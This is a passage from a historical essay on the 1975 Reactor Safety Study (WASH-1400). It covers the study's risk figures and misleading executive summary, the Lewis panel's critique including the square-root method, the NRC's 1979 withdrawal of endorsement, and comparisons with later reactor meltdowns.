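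The study estimated that most melts would do little harm to the public. In a plant with a large containment, the molten fuel would most likely take half a day to a day to melt through the concrete floor, and the soil would trap most of what escaped. The analysts expected fewer than one early death from a typical melt. They estimated that one melt in 170 would cause more than ten early deaths, and one in 500 would cause more than 100.

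The study's estimate of how often cores would melt deserves more trust than its estimate of the consequences. The AEC had reason to want a low frequency of core melts, but the analysts it paid reported a higher one than anybody had expected. It's hard to see how the AEC's interest could have produced that figure. The AEC also wanted the consequences to be low, and the study's low estimate of them rested on models of containment, weather and evacuation that no accident had tested. That estimate may still have been right, but a reader in 1975 had more reason to check it.

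In March 1975, before the study was finished, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The analysts had judged, without calculating, that fires were a minor risk. After the fire, they estimated that similar fires would cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the total rate from the other causes they had counted, and concluded that their earlier judgement still stood. The increase was well within the study's error band, but they calculated it only because a fire had happened, and they admitted that an estimate from one fire was of limited use. They also left sabotage out of the totals because they had found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

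### A new regulator publishes the study

A 1974 law split the Atomic Energy Commission while the study was still under way. On 19 January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over its regulatory work, but not its duty to promote nuclear power. The study group continued its work under the new agency, which published the final report that October.

Sources disagree about the date of the draft. Hendrie (1979), a policy statement that NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie sent to Congress, says the AEC circulated it in April 1974. The final report's foreword and Wellock both give August 1974. August is the better date, since the people who issued the draft wrote the foreword only a year later. April may refer to an earlier, more limited circulation. The draft drew about 90 letters of comment.

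Officials were already using the results to reassure people. Bartel describes how Dixy Lee Ray, by then the AEC's chairman, presented the first estimates to Congress in 1974. She compared the chance of a major accident with that of drawing four of a kind at poker twice. The chance of being dealt that hand twice in a row is about one in 17 million, close to the final report's figure for an accident with 100 early deaths at one reactor in one year. But for 100 reactors over thirty years, the report's figure comes to about one in 3,300.

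### The summary and "one in five billion"

The final report opened with a twelve-page executive summary. Its first three pages, headed "Introduction and Results", compared reactors with fires, air crashes, dam failures, earthquakes and meteorites. A table listed the yearly chance of death as one in 4,000 for motor vehicles, one in 2 million for lightning and one in 5 billion for accidents at 100 nuclear plants. The chance of a core melt, the result that had surprised the authors, did not appear until page eight, in the eleventh of 21 answers to questions.

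The figure of one in 5 billion comes from a short calculation in the main report. The 100 plants would cause an average of 0.003 early deaths a year, taking all possible accidents into account. About 15 million people lived within 25 miles of a plant. Dividing the yearly deaths by the number of people gives one in 5 billion.

The calculation counts only early deaths, those within about a year of the accident, so it leaves out nearly all the cancers. The NRC report gives an average for those of 0.07 deaths a year, continuing for about 30 years after an accident, or roughly two deaths for every year that the 100 plants run. Including these delayed deaths raises the average toll by a factor of about 700. The main report averaged these cancers over the whole US population of about 200 million, which made the average American's risk about one in 100 million a year.

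The figure of one in 5 billion conflicts with another table six pages later in the summary, which listed two deaths a year from reactor accidents among the same 15 million people, or one chance in 7.5 million. The summary did not explain the gap, but the delayed cancers account for it almost exactly. A reader who noticed only the first table would have thought the risk nearly 700 times smaller than the second table implied.

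Even so, two deaths a year is far fewer than the 160 Americans killed by lightning in the year the summary used. Leaving out delayed deaths greatly exaggerated the margin in favour of reactors but did not change the ranking. The ranking depended much more on whether the calculated probabilities were right. The figures for cars and lightning came from public records, while those for reactors were calculated for accidents that nobody had ever observed. The summary printed both in one table that did not mark the difference.

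The omission matters more in the worst case, which the study put at 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. The same accident would cause 1,500 fatal cancers a year for about 30 years, or 45,000 in all. The main report gave the yearly number but not the total. It noted that the yearly number would add about 9% to the normal cancer rate among the 10 million people exposed, too little to show up clearly in the statistics.

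According to the summary, the consequences were smaller than earlier studies had led people to believe, because those studies had "deliberately maximized" them. Yet its worst case of 3,300 early deaths was almost the same as the 3,400 in WASH-740, though the new study assumed a reactor with at least five times the electrical output. The main change since 1957 was that the worst case now had a calculated probability of one in a billion, which had also been the most optimistic answer in the 1957 poll.

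The summary's ratio of 10,000 to one covered only accidents that kill large numbers of people, but the NRC's press release of 30 October 1975, which Hendrie quotes at length, applied it to "fatal accidents" in general. The release also repeated the figure of one in 5 billion as the chance that someone living near a plant would be "fatally injured" in a reactor accident. That wording suggests sudden deaths but doesn't make clear that the figure excludes cancers.

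The release did mention delayed illness. It said that in an accident with a probability of one in a million, most such effects would be too small a share of the normal rate to detect easily. The study predicted 170 cancer deaths a year for such an accident, or about 5,000 over 30 years. These deaths would be real even though statisticians might well be unable to pick them out among some 500,000 ordinary ones.

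The new agency had no duty to promote nuclear power, but its chairman praised the report in the release as an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk. The summary kept the comparison with everyday dangers that Ramey had asked for three years earlier. The NRC had inherited the study group and its nearly finished report, and may not have wanted to begin by disowning them.

The summary stated candidly that the study made no judgement on whether the risk was acceptable, and that nobody could prove every possible accident had been considered. It was less forthcoming about the future. Its nineteenth question was how likely a meltdown would be in the year 2000 if the country had 1,000 reactors. The summary gave no figure, on the grounds that newer plants ought to be safer than the ones studied. At the rate the study had calculated for existing plants, 1,000 reactors would have a core melt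 about once every 20 years.

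## The Lewis Committee's review and the withdrawal of endorsement

The Rasmussen study drew criticism as soon as the AEC circulated the draft in August 1974. The agency's regulatory staff appointed a task force to review it, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) sent Rasmussen the task force's comments that December. Outside critics were harsher. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC* (1974), the Union and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the draft's figure. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Union, wrote their joint report with an analyst from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas.

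Kendall then led a review of the study's final version for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The review, *The risks of nuclear power reactors* (1977), considered plans for as many as 1,000 reactors by 2000. Brown (1977), in *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths*, reported that the review forecast more than 14,000 deaths from reactor accidents by 2000 if the country built reactors on a large scale. The Rasmussen study estimated about two deaths a year for every 100 reactors. A fleet growing steadily from about 70 reactors to 1,000 would run for roughly 12,000 reactor-years by 2000, which at that rate would mean about 250 deaths. If the Union assumed a fleet of that size, its forecast was more than 50 times higher.

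The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had pressed the AEC for better evidence on severe accidents, raised narrower objections. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) record of talks with other agencies lists only two major disagreements with the final version. The EPA thought the study's cancer estimate was off by a factor of four, and that a failed shutdown at a boiling-water reactor was ten times more likely than the analysts had calculated. Such objections are easier to settle than a dispute over the total, because the critic identifies which step is thought to be wrong. The EPA also feared that people would misuse the study, and urged the NRC to document any misuse promptly.

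The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was itself misusing the Reactor Safety Study. A comment letter in the NRC's files quotes an environmental statement for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, which said the study had found the risk of accidental radiation exposure "acceptably low". The Reactor Safety Study had expressly left open whether the risk was acceptable.

Representative Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat, chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC and held hearings on the study in June 1976. In a January 1979 television discussion, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he recalled objecting to the study being used to help pass the Price-Anderson insurance law, which by then was up for renewal. The AEC had intended that use. Hendrie recounts that the AEC's chairman told Congress in 1972 that the study would provide a basis for recommendations on extending the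 law.

In March 1977 Udall asked the NRC to convene a group, including critics from outside the agency, to write a new summary. The commissioners refused, saying the existing summary recorded the views of the people who had done the study. They instead offered an independent review of the published criticisms and of risk assessment methods. Udall agreed, but insisted that the reviewers state clearly what the study did and did not establish about reactor safety. The review exposed the study to much wider examination than a new summary would have.

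### Seven reviewers

The NRC set up the panel in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist who had chaired the American Physical Society's 1975 study group on reactor safety, which had also commented on the Rasmussen study. The NRC deliberately chose past critics of the Rasmussen study, past defenders and people who had taken no position.

| Member | Employer | Earlier connection |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Lewis | University of California, Santa Barbara | Chaired the Physical Society group |
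| Robert Budnitz | Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Member of the Physical Society group |
| Herbert Kouts | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Former head of reactor safety research at the AEC and the NRC |
| Walter Loewenstein | Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body | His employer had commented on the study |
| William Rowe | Environmental Protection Agency | His employer had commented on the study |
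| Frank von Hippel | Princeton University | Member of the Physical Society group and a public critic of the study |
| Fredrik Zachariasen | California Institute of Technology | None listed |

Saul Levine had been the study's staff director, and by 1977 he ran the NRC's research office. He approached Lewis on the commissioners' behalf, and the two redrafted the panel's charter and drew up its list of members. In August 1978, a month before the panel reported, Budnitz became Levine's deputy.

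Lewis defended keeping Budnitz in a letter to the NRC's chairman. He vouched for Budnitz's honesty and argued that similar questions could be raised about his own record, Kouts's years at the AEC and von Hippel's published criticism. He supposed that several members might also have NRC money for their research. He did not accept that only people with no experience of a subject are credible. This is a good argument for a panel whose members lean in different directions and can check each other's work, but it does less to excuse Levine's part in the selection. However, the panel's findings were bad for the study Levine had managed, so his influence can hardly explain them.

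### The square-root calculation

The panel's best-known criticism concerns the study's calculation for three neighbouring control rods, each of which fails about once in 10,000 attempts (10^-4). The optimistic model, in which the rods fail independently, gave 10^-12 for losing all three. The pessimistic model, in which 1% of single failures take all three, gave 10^-6. The analysts combined the two by taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product:

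√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9.

Lewis and colleagues set out what an analyst with several competing models should do. Each model *M* gives a probability of failure *P*(*M*). The analyst assigns it a weight *Q*(*M*), which is the chance that this model is the right one, and adds up the products:

*P* = Σ *P*(*M*) × *Q*(*M*).

If the two rod models are equally credible, the estimate is half of 10^-12 plus half of 10^-6, or about 5 × 10^-7. This is 500 times the study's figure, and almost all of it comes from the pessimistic model. The panel rounded it to one in a million. The table shows how the estimate changes with the weight on the pessimistic model.

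| Method | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean, as in the study | 1 in a billion |
| Average, 50% weight on the pessimistic model | 1 in 2 million |
| Average, 10% weight | 1 in 10 million |
| Average, 1% weight | 1 in 100 million |
| Average, 0.1% weight | about 1 in a billion |

An analyst could reach the study's figure by a weighted average only by being 99.9% sure that the rods fail independently. Nobody had grounds for that confidence, because a single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a German reactor.

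The analysts justified the square root by assuming that the possible answers followed a log-normal curve and that their two models lay equally far from its middle. Lewis and his colleagues saw no reason to believe either assumption. Even if both were true, the square root would give the median, while the expected number of failures depends on the mean. If the two models mark the ends of the middle 90% of such a curve, the mean is about one in 150,000, which is worse than the pessimistic model. The method can also produce the absurd result that the estimate improves a hundredfold while the main danger stays the same. If the analysts had considered four rods instead of three, and a common cause could still disable all of them, the optimistic figure would have dropped to 10^-16 and the square root to 10^-11.

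The panel recommended giving only an upper and a lower bound in such cases, and a lower bound of one in a trillion was too low to be of any use. It much preferred the NRC staff's later analysis of failed shutdowns, which started from the German defect. That was one disabled shutdown system in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of action when needed is

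1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 6 × 10^-5,

or about one in 17,000. This was four to five times higher than the 1975 estimate for the same failure. The EPA's factor of ten thus had the right direction and was within about a factor of two of the panel's figure.

A 500-fold error in one step therefore did not make the whole study 500 times too optimistic. According to Lewis and colleagues, the square root caused so much uproar because it was mathematically well defined, so critics could prove it wrong. In most other disputes about the study, each side could only assert that the other was wrong. The study's defenders also hurt their own case. The panel thought the NRC staff should long since have given up their "stubborn defense of this indefensible calculation".

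### Common causes and missing accidents

The rods are one example of common-cause failure, which the panel considered a weakness of the whole study. Independent safeguards are unlikely to all fail at once, and engineers can learn from the harmless failures of individual safeguards. If an accident requires three such failures, each with a chance of one in 100, then 10,000 demands will produce about 300 failures but only a 1% chance of even one accident. A fire or an earthquake that disables all three safeguards at once can cause an accident without any earlier failures to learn from.

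The analysts looked for common causes mainly along the accident paths they had already selected as important. The panel objected that a common cause might make an apparently negligible path likely, and that the analysts would have discarded such a path before checking it for common causes. It was not convinced by the study's arguments that nothing important was missing. Because it could not calculate the effect of any omission either, it recommended defending plants against the events that start such failures. It listed eight: fire, earthquakes, violence, explosions and flying debris, massive electrical failure, human error, floods and storms.

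The study's analysts dismissed earthquakes too quickly, for example. They concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk because at least two safety systems would have to fail before the core melted. They used the square-root method to estimate the chance of losing both, but forgot to allow for the number of different pairs that might fail. Two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had used other assumptions and found that earthquakes might add a good deal to the risk. The panel did not decide between the two results, but it no longer accepted that the risk from earthquakes, fires or accidents started by people was negligible.

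The panel also asked whether the study had missed any accident big enough to double the total risk. Nobody had shown that one existed in the three years since publication, but some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. Von Hippel went further in a footnote to the statement in the panel's summary that the method is sound. He doubted estimates far below the limit of experience, which the calculation was meant to produce. If he was right, better data on valves and pumps would improve the ranking of accidents but would not justify a figure like one in 20,000.

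Extending the analysis from two reactors to 100 added to the uncertainty. The boiling-water plant had the pump trip that many plants lacked, and the pressurised-water plant belonged to a class with good protection against failed shutdowns. Both were therefore better protected against this type of accident than many of the plants they represented. Rasmussen's team had expressed concern about the extension but made it anyway. The panel thought the study's error band was too narrow but did not have time to work out a better one.

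### The valves at Browns Ferry

The fire at Browns Ferry in March 1975 gave the analysts a real common-cause failure to calculate. Lewis and colleagues describe it as the most serious accident at an American commercial water-cooled reactor up to then. It damaged various systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping their cables apart. Seven of the reactor's eleven relief valves, which let out steam and kept the pressure low, failed early in the fire. After five and a half hours the other four failed, leaving the operators with one small pump, designed for a different purpose, to replace the water that was boiling away. They got valves working again in time.

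Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the fuel was hotter and the water was boiling away faster. They assumed that the valves failed at random, at a constant rate, with an average life of 5.5 hours, the time observed. The chance of failure by time *t*, in hours, is then 1 − e^(−*t*/5.5), which at 5.5 hours is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Because the analysts used the observed time as both the average life and the deadline, the formula would have given 63% whatever that time was, so the result contains no information about the valves.

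The valves had failed from a common cause rather than at random. They worked on compressed air from a shared tank, and the operators had used them so often that the tank ran out. The panel compared the calculation to one for a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol. The same formula would give the car about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

In this case the mistake probably made the fire look more dangerous than it was, since a tank of air would not have emptied much earlier without heavier use. But the panel also objected to using such curves for repair times, because a constant repair rate allows for repairs that take almost no time, which makes an accident look less dangerous. Overall, the study estimated that a fire like this one had a one in 300 chance of melting the core. The panel refused to say whether that was too high or too low, or whether the fire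 had been a "near miss". It thought people had spent too much effort arguing over the label and too little learning from the event.

Both sides could cite the Browns Ferry fire. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Kendall spoke of an incident that many regarded as a near miss, in which all of a reactor's backup systems had failed. John Taylor, head of Westinghouse's reactor division, replied that the fire had killed nobody. The panel's account partly supports both positions. Human error started the fire and careless construction made it worse, but the operators saved the reactor by improvising, and the study had given almost no credit for improvisation in its other accident sequences.

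### Errors in both directions

The panel found reasons to think that the estimated chance of a core melt was too low, including common-cause failures, failed shutdowns, earthquakes and accidents that nobody had thought of. It also found reasons to think that the estimate was too high. The analysts had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit, and had left out most of what resourceful operators could do. Failed shutdowns were the only one of these major effects that the panel could quantify. It therefore could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low, which did not mean that the errors had cancelled out.

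The panel's findings on casualties suggested more clearly that the study's estimates were too low. The study assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever the normal rate. Some specialists thought that radiation multiplies the normal rate, which rises steeply with age. If this held for all cancers, the study's total would be multiplied by about 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years, or by about four if it lasted for life. The second factor is the same size as the EPA's disagreement. None of the panel's members was a biologist, and the panel did not choose between the models. For early deaths, the study assumed that evacuation would go badly one time in three. The panel thought that this bad case might well be the average one, which would make early deaths about three times higher.

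The panel nevertheless wanted the NRC to use the method more, because the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small pipe breaks, human error and routine disturbances. The agency had thus publicly used the study's total, its least reliable result, and neglected its ranking of accidents, which was among its most reliable.

### Why the errors survived review

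Rasmussen's team had asked for comments on the draft, yet the square root error and others remained in the final version. Lewis and colleagues gave several reasons. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no consecutive page numbers or index. Following one calculation meant going from the main report to one appendix and then another, often without finding the answer. About thirty pages on common-cause failure appeared verbatim in two places, and a third part referred readers to both without noting that the text was the same.

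Few outsiders could have checked so large a study, and many of the country's experts on the subject worked in the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions". An engineer at a reactor manufacturer had little to gain by finding that a reassuring study was wrong. Most outside groups with a reason to look for errors lacked the staff and money for a complete check.

The study's staff often answered criticism defensively. Many reviewers had asked them to label the graphs in the summary "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", which would have made clear that the graphs left out later cancers, but the staff did not do so. To defend the fault-tree method, they produced 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the observed one. They did not mention that the cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends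 on a single part with a known record. They also told critics that radioactive strontium seeping into a small river would stay well below the legal limit for drinking water. The panel repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and found a concentration ten times the limit.

One reviewer told the panel that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version. It is hard to see how he reached 34, since he judged 14 of the written replies and four of the revisions adequate, which would seem to leave 27. Perhaps he counted some deficiencies as remaining even when the staff had answered the comment well. The panel quoted his count to illustrate the process but did not endorse the criticisms behind it.

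Critics had also made the process worse. The panel complained that in reactor safety a "peer comment" had come to mean anything written by anybody, with or without evidence, which made the good ones hard to find. It understood how the NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality", but thought they should have learned to tell the good comments from the rest. It also criticized the study for inviting political argument by comparing reactors with everyday dangers in the same document as the technical work.

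The most serious charge came from Daniel Ford, the executive director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who told the panel that the study's team had deliberately avoided collecting information that might show safety systems to be unreliable. He cited two memoranda by a team member, E. Gilbert, on how to treat quality control in building and running reactors. Gilbert wrote that the team could either gather only documents that supported confidence in the existing system or examine the faults that inspectors had found. He recommended the second approach, but the final report left out a long section on the subject.

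The panel wrote that the team should never have seriously considered the first approach, but rejected the charge of dishonesty as without merit. The explanations for the missing section are hard to reconcile. The study team called the material irrelevant to its task, while Gilbert told the panel that the facts were "indisputable" but that opponents of nuclear power could have misused them, and that Rasmussen and Levine had been right to leave them out. If Gilbert was right about the motive, concern about public reaction affected what readers were allowed to see, though not necessarily the calculations. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the panel's report and gave no reason there. Levine, who had helped choose the panel, also had the most at stake personally in this part.

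### The policy statement of January 1979

The panel reported in September 1978, and the NRC then had to decide what to do with a study it had praised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978) is the transcript of a meeting that December. In it, a staff member, Bunch, admitted that his colleagues could not agree on what the panel had said. People seemed to find in its report the opinions they already held. Commissioner John Ahearne had understood from Lewis that the numbers were too uncertain to use even for comparisons, but some staff thought comparisons were still permissible. Bunch also described the panel as not really independent, since it included both ardent supporters and passionate critics of the study. When Ahearne pressed him on this, Bunch said he was not alleging bias.

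Ahearne also objected when Bunch made the panel's criticism of the summary sound like a disagreement about tone. NRC correspondence had called the summary a fair and accurate explanation of the study in layman's terms, but Lewis had told the commissioners that it was not a summary of the study at all and should not have been attached to the report.

The commissioners accepted the panel's findings on 18 January 1979. In the policy statement that Hendrie sent to three congressional committees, they withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. They said they no longer regarded the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable, and they did not offer another estimate.

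The commissioners did not withdraw the study itself. The staff could still use parts of it where the data were good enough, and the commissioners supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation. Detailed instructions to the staff set limits on each use.

| Use | Instruction to NRC staff |
|---|---|
| Comparing reactors with other dangers | Show the wide uncertainty, and note how hard it is to trust estimates far below what experience supports |
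| Ranking possible accidents | Allowed where the cases are similar enough for weak data not to spoil the comparison |
| Estimating a subsystem's chance of failure | Only with adequate data, and with the uncertainty calculated or a cautious analysis |
| Making a regulatory decision | Never use the study's probabilities as the main basis |
| Licensing a particular site | Do not rely on the study's casualty model until someone has improved and tested it |
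| Sending out copies of the study | Enclose the panel's report and the policy statement |

The first instruction is similar to von Hippel's footnote. His colleagues had not joined him in the doubt he expressed there, but the NRC now required its staff to mention it whenever they compared reactors with other risks. The commissioners followed the panel's printed report in allowing comparisons within the study, with precautions. They also ordered the staff to find out how much past licensing decisions had relied on the study, so that they could judge whether the reliance had been justified.

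Five days later, the interested parties gave their own interpretations of the decision on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, each emphasizing the part that suited him. Kendall said that the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe had been demolished, and he wanted the NRC to re-examine every operating plant. The official reassurance had indeed lost its numerical support, though he conceded that this did not prove reactors unsafe. Taylor said that the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement and would make more use of the method. He was right about the method, but the commissioners had explicitly disowned both the summary and the overall estimate. His better argument was that nobody had used the study's low figures to relax the industry's engineering standards, which predated the study.

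Kendall did not accuse Rasmussen of dishonesty, although his colleague Ford had accused the study's team of it. Kendall thought the AEC had badly needed a report saying that reactors were safe, and that such things sometimes come out the way people want, "consciously or unconsciously". Udall also believed that Rasmussen had worked conscientiously, but that he was trying to quantify things that could not be quantified.

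Lewis thought reactors were no less safe than before, but that people now knew less about how safe they were. He did not think his panel's findings justified re-examining every plant. He suggested instead that an outside body investigate minor reactor incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does with air accidents, so that the regulator would not be reviewing itself. He said such a body might make the process a little more credible even if it discovered nothing new.

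## Reactor and Space Shuttle estimates compared with later accidents

Ten weeks after the NRC's commissioners disowned the Rasmussen study's overall estimate, a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It was the first meltdown at a large commercial plant, and so the first accident anyone could compare with the study.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from taking over. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release steam, then stuck open. According to the *Report Of The President's Commission* on the accident, the valve's light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators trusted the light, and the reactor lost water for more than two hours. They also turned off pumps needed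 to cool the core.

A valve stuck open drains a reactor much as a small broken pipe does. Rasmussen's analysts had found that small breaks contributed most to the chance of a core melt at Surry, and that human error also contributed substantially. A later expert review, which Taylor (1990) forwarded to the NRC's commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, said the Three Mile Island accident had in effect confirmed the study's prediction. But the study had predicted only the type of accident. As Bartel notes, its analysis of Surry contained no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and switched off the pumps they needed, and the Three Mile Island reactor came from a different manufacturer than Surry's.

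The study had also expected the containment to hold in most melts, and at Three Mile Island it did. Thomas Pigford, a member of the president's commission, wrote in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* (1979) that the study had suggested far greater core damage, and far larger releases into the containment, than had occurred. At the time, no one could look inside the reactor. Inspections in the 1980s found that about half the core had melted, so his point about core damage was premature.

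The NRC had failed to act on the finding about small breaks. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the agency had concentrated on large leaks and paid too little attention to small ones. In 1976 the NRC's own advisory committee, reviewing the plant's licence, had asked for more study of possible accidents, including improbable ones. The President's Commission found that NRC staff labelled the request a "generic issue" and licensed the plant two years later without resolving it. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which Congress's auditors surveyed eight investigations, adds that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had thought most of them unimportant.

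Thomas Murley, who had helped Rasmussen and later held a senior post at the NRC, recalled in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the withdrawal of endorsement had "a chilling effect on the staff". That can't be the main reason the finding on small breaks was neglected, because the finding had been in print for more than three years and the withdrawal was only ten weeks old when the accident happened. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) quotes a better explanation, given in 1983 by Robert Bernero, an NRC official. He thought the nuclear community had become preoccupied with using risk analysis to judge plants against a safety goal and had neglected using it to manage risks, which had anticipated an accident of this type. If he was right, the wish for a reassuring total did harm even where the calculations were sound, because it drew attention away from the useful results.

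Representative Morris Udall, who had pressed for the Lewis review, said at a hearing recorded in the U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980) that he had begun to accept the industry's assurances after 400 reactor-years without a fatality. If the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of a core melt in that period was only about 2%, so the accident was some evidence against the estimate. The evidence was weak because a count made just after an accident exaggerates the rate. American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without a second melt. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is about 22%.

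### Five melted cores

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and they add more than 400 each year. The cores of five large reactors have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The study's draft rate of one in 17,000 per reactor-year implies about 1.2 meltdowns in that time.

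Fukushima's three core melts had one cause. Bartel describes how the plant still had emergency power after the earthquake and lost it when the tsunami arrived. Because the three melts are not independent evidence, a test of the 1975 study might fairly count three accidents instead of five melts. The table gives the chance of a record at least this bad under different readings of the study's estimate. It assumes independent events, which is reasonable for the three accidents but not for the five melts.

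| Rate assumed | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (final report's median) | 1.0 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 17,000 (draft) | 1.2 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 12,000 (mean implied by the error band) | 1.7 | 23% | 3% |
| 1 in 4,000 (top of the error band) | 5.0 | 88% | 56% |

The record is worse than the study's median estimate when we count accidents, but it is not surprising, especially compared with the mean. It matches the very top of the study's range when we count each core melt separately. Fukushima also exposed a gap in the method, which calculates risk for one reactor at a time and so cannot give the chance that neighbouring reactors will melt together.

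The comparison is also limited because the study covered only two American designs. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type with a graphite core and no Western-style containment. Fukushima is a more relevant comparison, because its reactors were General Electric boiling-water models broadly like the one at Peach Bottom. The study had identified a complete loss of power as an important route to a melt, and that is what happened at Fukushima. But the study's total covered only accidents that began inside the plant, and it did not assess hazards on the Japanese coast.

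Counting more accidents would make the record look worse. Some fuel melted at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and again in 1980. Adding these four accidents would bring the total to nine. However, the reactors were prototypes or gas-cooled, and most of the accidents damaged only a few fuel elements.

Published estimates differ for the same reason. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) counted four core melts, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in 14,500 reactor-years. That is about one in 3,600, which the paper lowered to one in 5,000. For a fleet of 440 reactors, the lower rate means a melt somewhere every 10 years or so. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) measured accidents by their cost.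 It estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. For about 400 reactors, the Three Mile Island estimate implies one accident in 6,000 to 12,000 reactor-years, quite close to the rate from the simple count of three accidents.

Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, objected that simple counts wrongly treat accidents as independent and the rate as constant. Their own model gives more weight to recent events. Fukushima alone raised its estimate of the chance of a meltdown in the following year tenfold, which shows how little data there is.

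Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel who later ran the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". That is fair if "more or less" allows for an error of a factor of three to five. The record cannot show whether bias caused such an error, because honest analysts who overlooked tsunamis would have produced the same underestimate as analysts who wanted a low number.

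The study's casualty estimates match the record better. They implied that most meltdowns would cause no early deaths from radiation, and neither Three Mile Island nor Fukushima caused any. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, but the study did not cover reactors of its design.

### The NRC's second attempt

In December 1990 the NRC published a successor, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150). It covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, which allowed a direct comparison with the 1975 results. Its median estimates for accidents starting inside the plant were about one in 40,000 for Surry and one in 500,000 for Peach Bottom. Both were lower than in 1975, though the two studies' error bands overlapped.

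The NRC attributed the fall to the owners' improvements to the plants and to analysts' better methods and data. At Surry, analysts had discovered that the seals on the main coolant pumps could fail, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks to ten times the 1975 study's figure. But the owner had since connected the emergency water systems of Surry's two reactors so that each could supply the other, and the estimated chance of a small leak melting the core still fell. A loss of all power was now the main danger at both plants.

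The pump seals are evidence against another of Budnitz's judgements, that the 1975 study had missed no important accident sequence. They are also a reason why the lower total does not show that the earlier one was right. The plants had changed between the two estimates, and part of the earlier figure had been right only because errors offset each other.

The successor study allowed an unusual test of interested parties' estimates, because its analysts ran the same plant models with two sets of earthquake forecasts. One set came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the other from the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute. At Peach Bottom, the average chance of a core melt from an earthquake was about one in 13,000 with Livermore's forecasts and about one in 300,000 with the industry's. The two results for Surry differed by a factor of about five. Livermore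 revised its forecasts downwards in the early 1990s, bringing them closer to the industry's, so a reader who had discounted the industry's number because of its source would have gone too far.

The NRC arranged a much more thorough peer review than the 1975 study had received. One panel had already examined the first draft. In June 1989 the agency set up a second panel under Herbert Kouts, a member of the Lewis panel, to examine the second draft in public meetings. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, ran its own review. According to Taylor, the Kouts panel and the Society both recommended that the NRC publish the study as soon as possible. The NRC printed the comments on both drafts with its replies.

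The reviewers were experts, but few were detached from the subject. The nine members of Kouts's panel included Rasmussen, whose own study was part of the comparison, and John Taylor of the Electric Power Research Institute, who had defended reactors on television for Westinghouse in 1979. Leo LeSage chaired the Nuclear Society's review and also sat on Kouts's panel, so the two endorsements were not fully independent. Regulators and specialists from Sweden, Germany and Britain broadened the panel, but it had no public critic comparable to Frank von Hippel, who served on the Lewis panel.

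### A critic's audit of the plant studies

In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told every plant owner to look for weaknesses in its plant, and all of them chose to use a probabilistic risk assessment. In a 2000 report, Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the owners assumed their plants obeyed every rule, had no design errors and did not age. Yet owners reported more than 1,000 violations a year, and the NRC had recorded 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, nearly one a day. The NRC's head of research had conceded at a public meeting in 1999 that the assessments did not deal with design failures.

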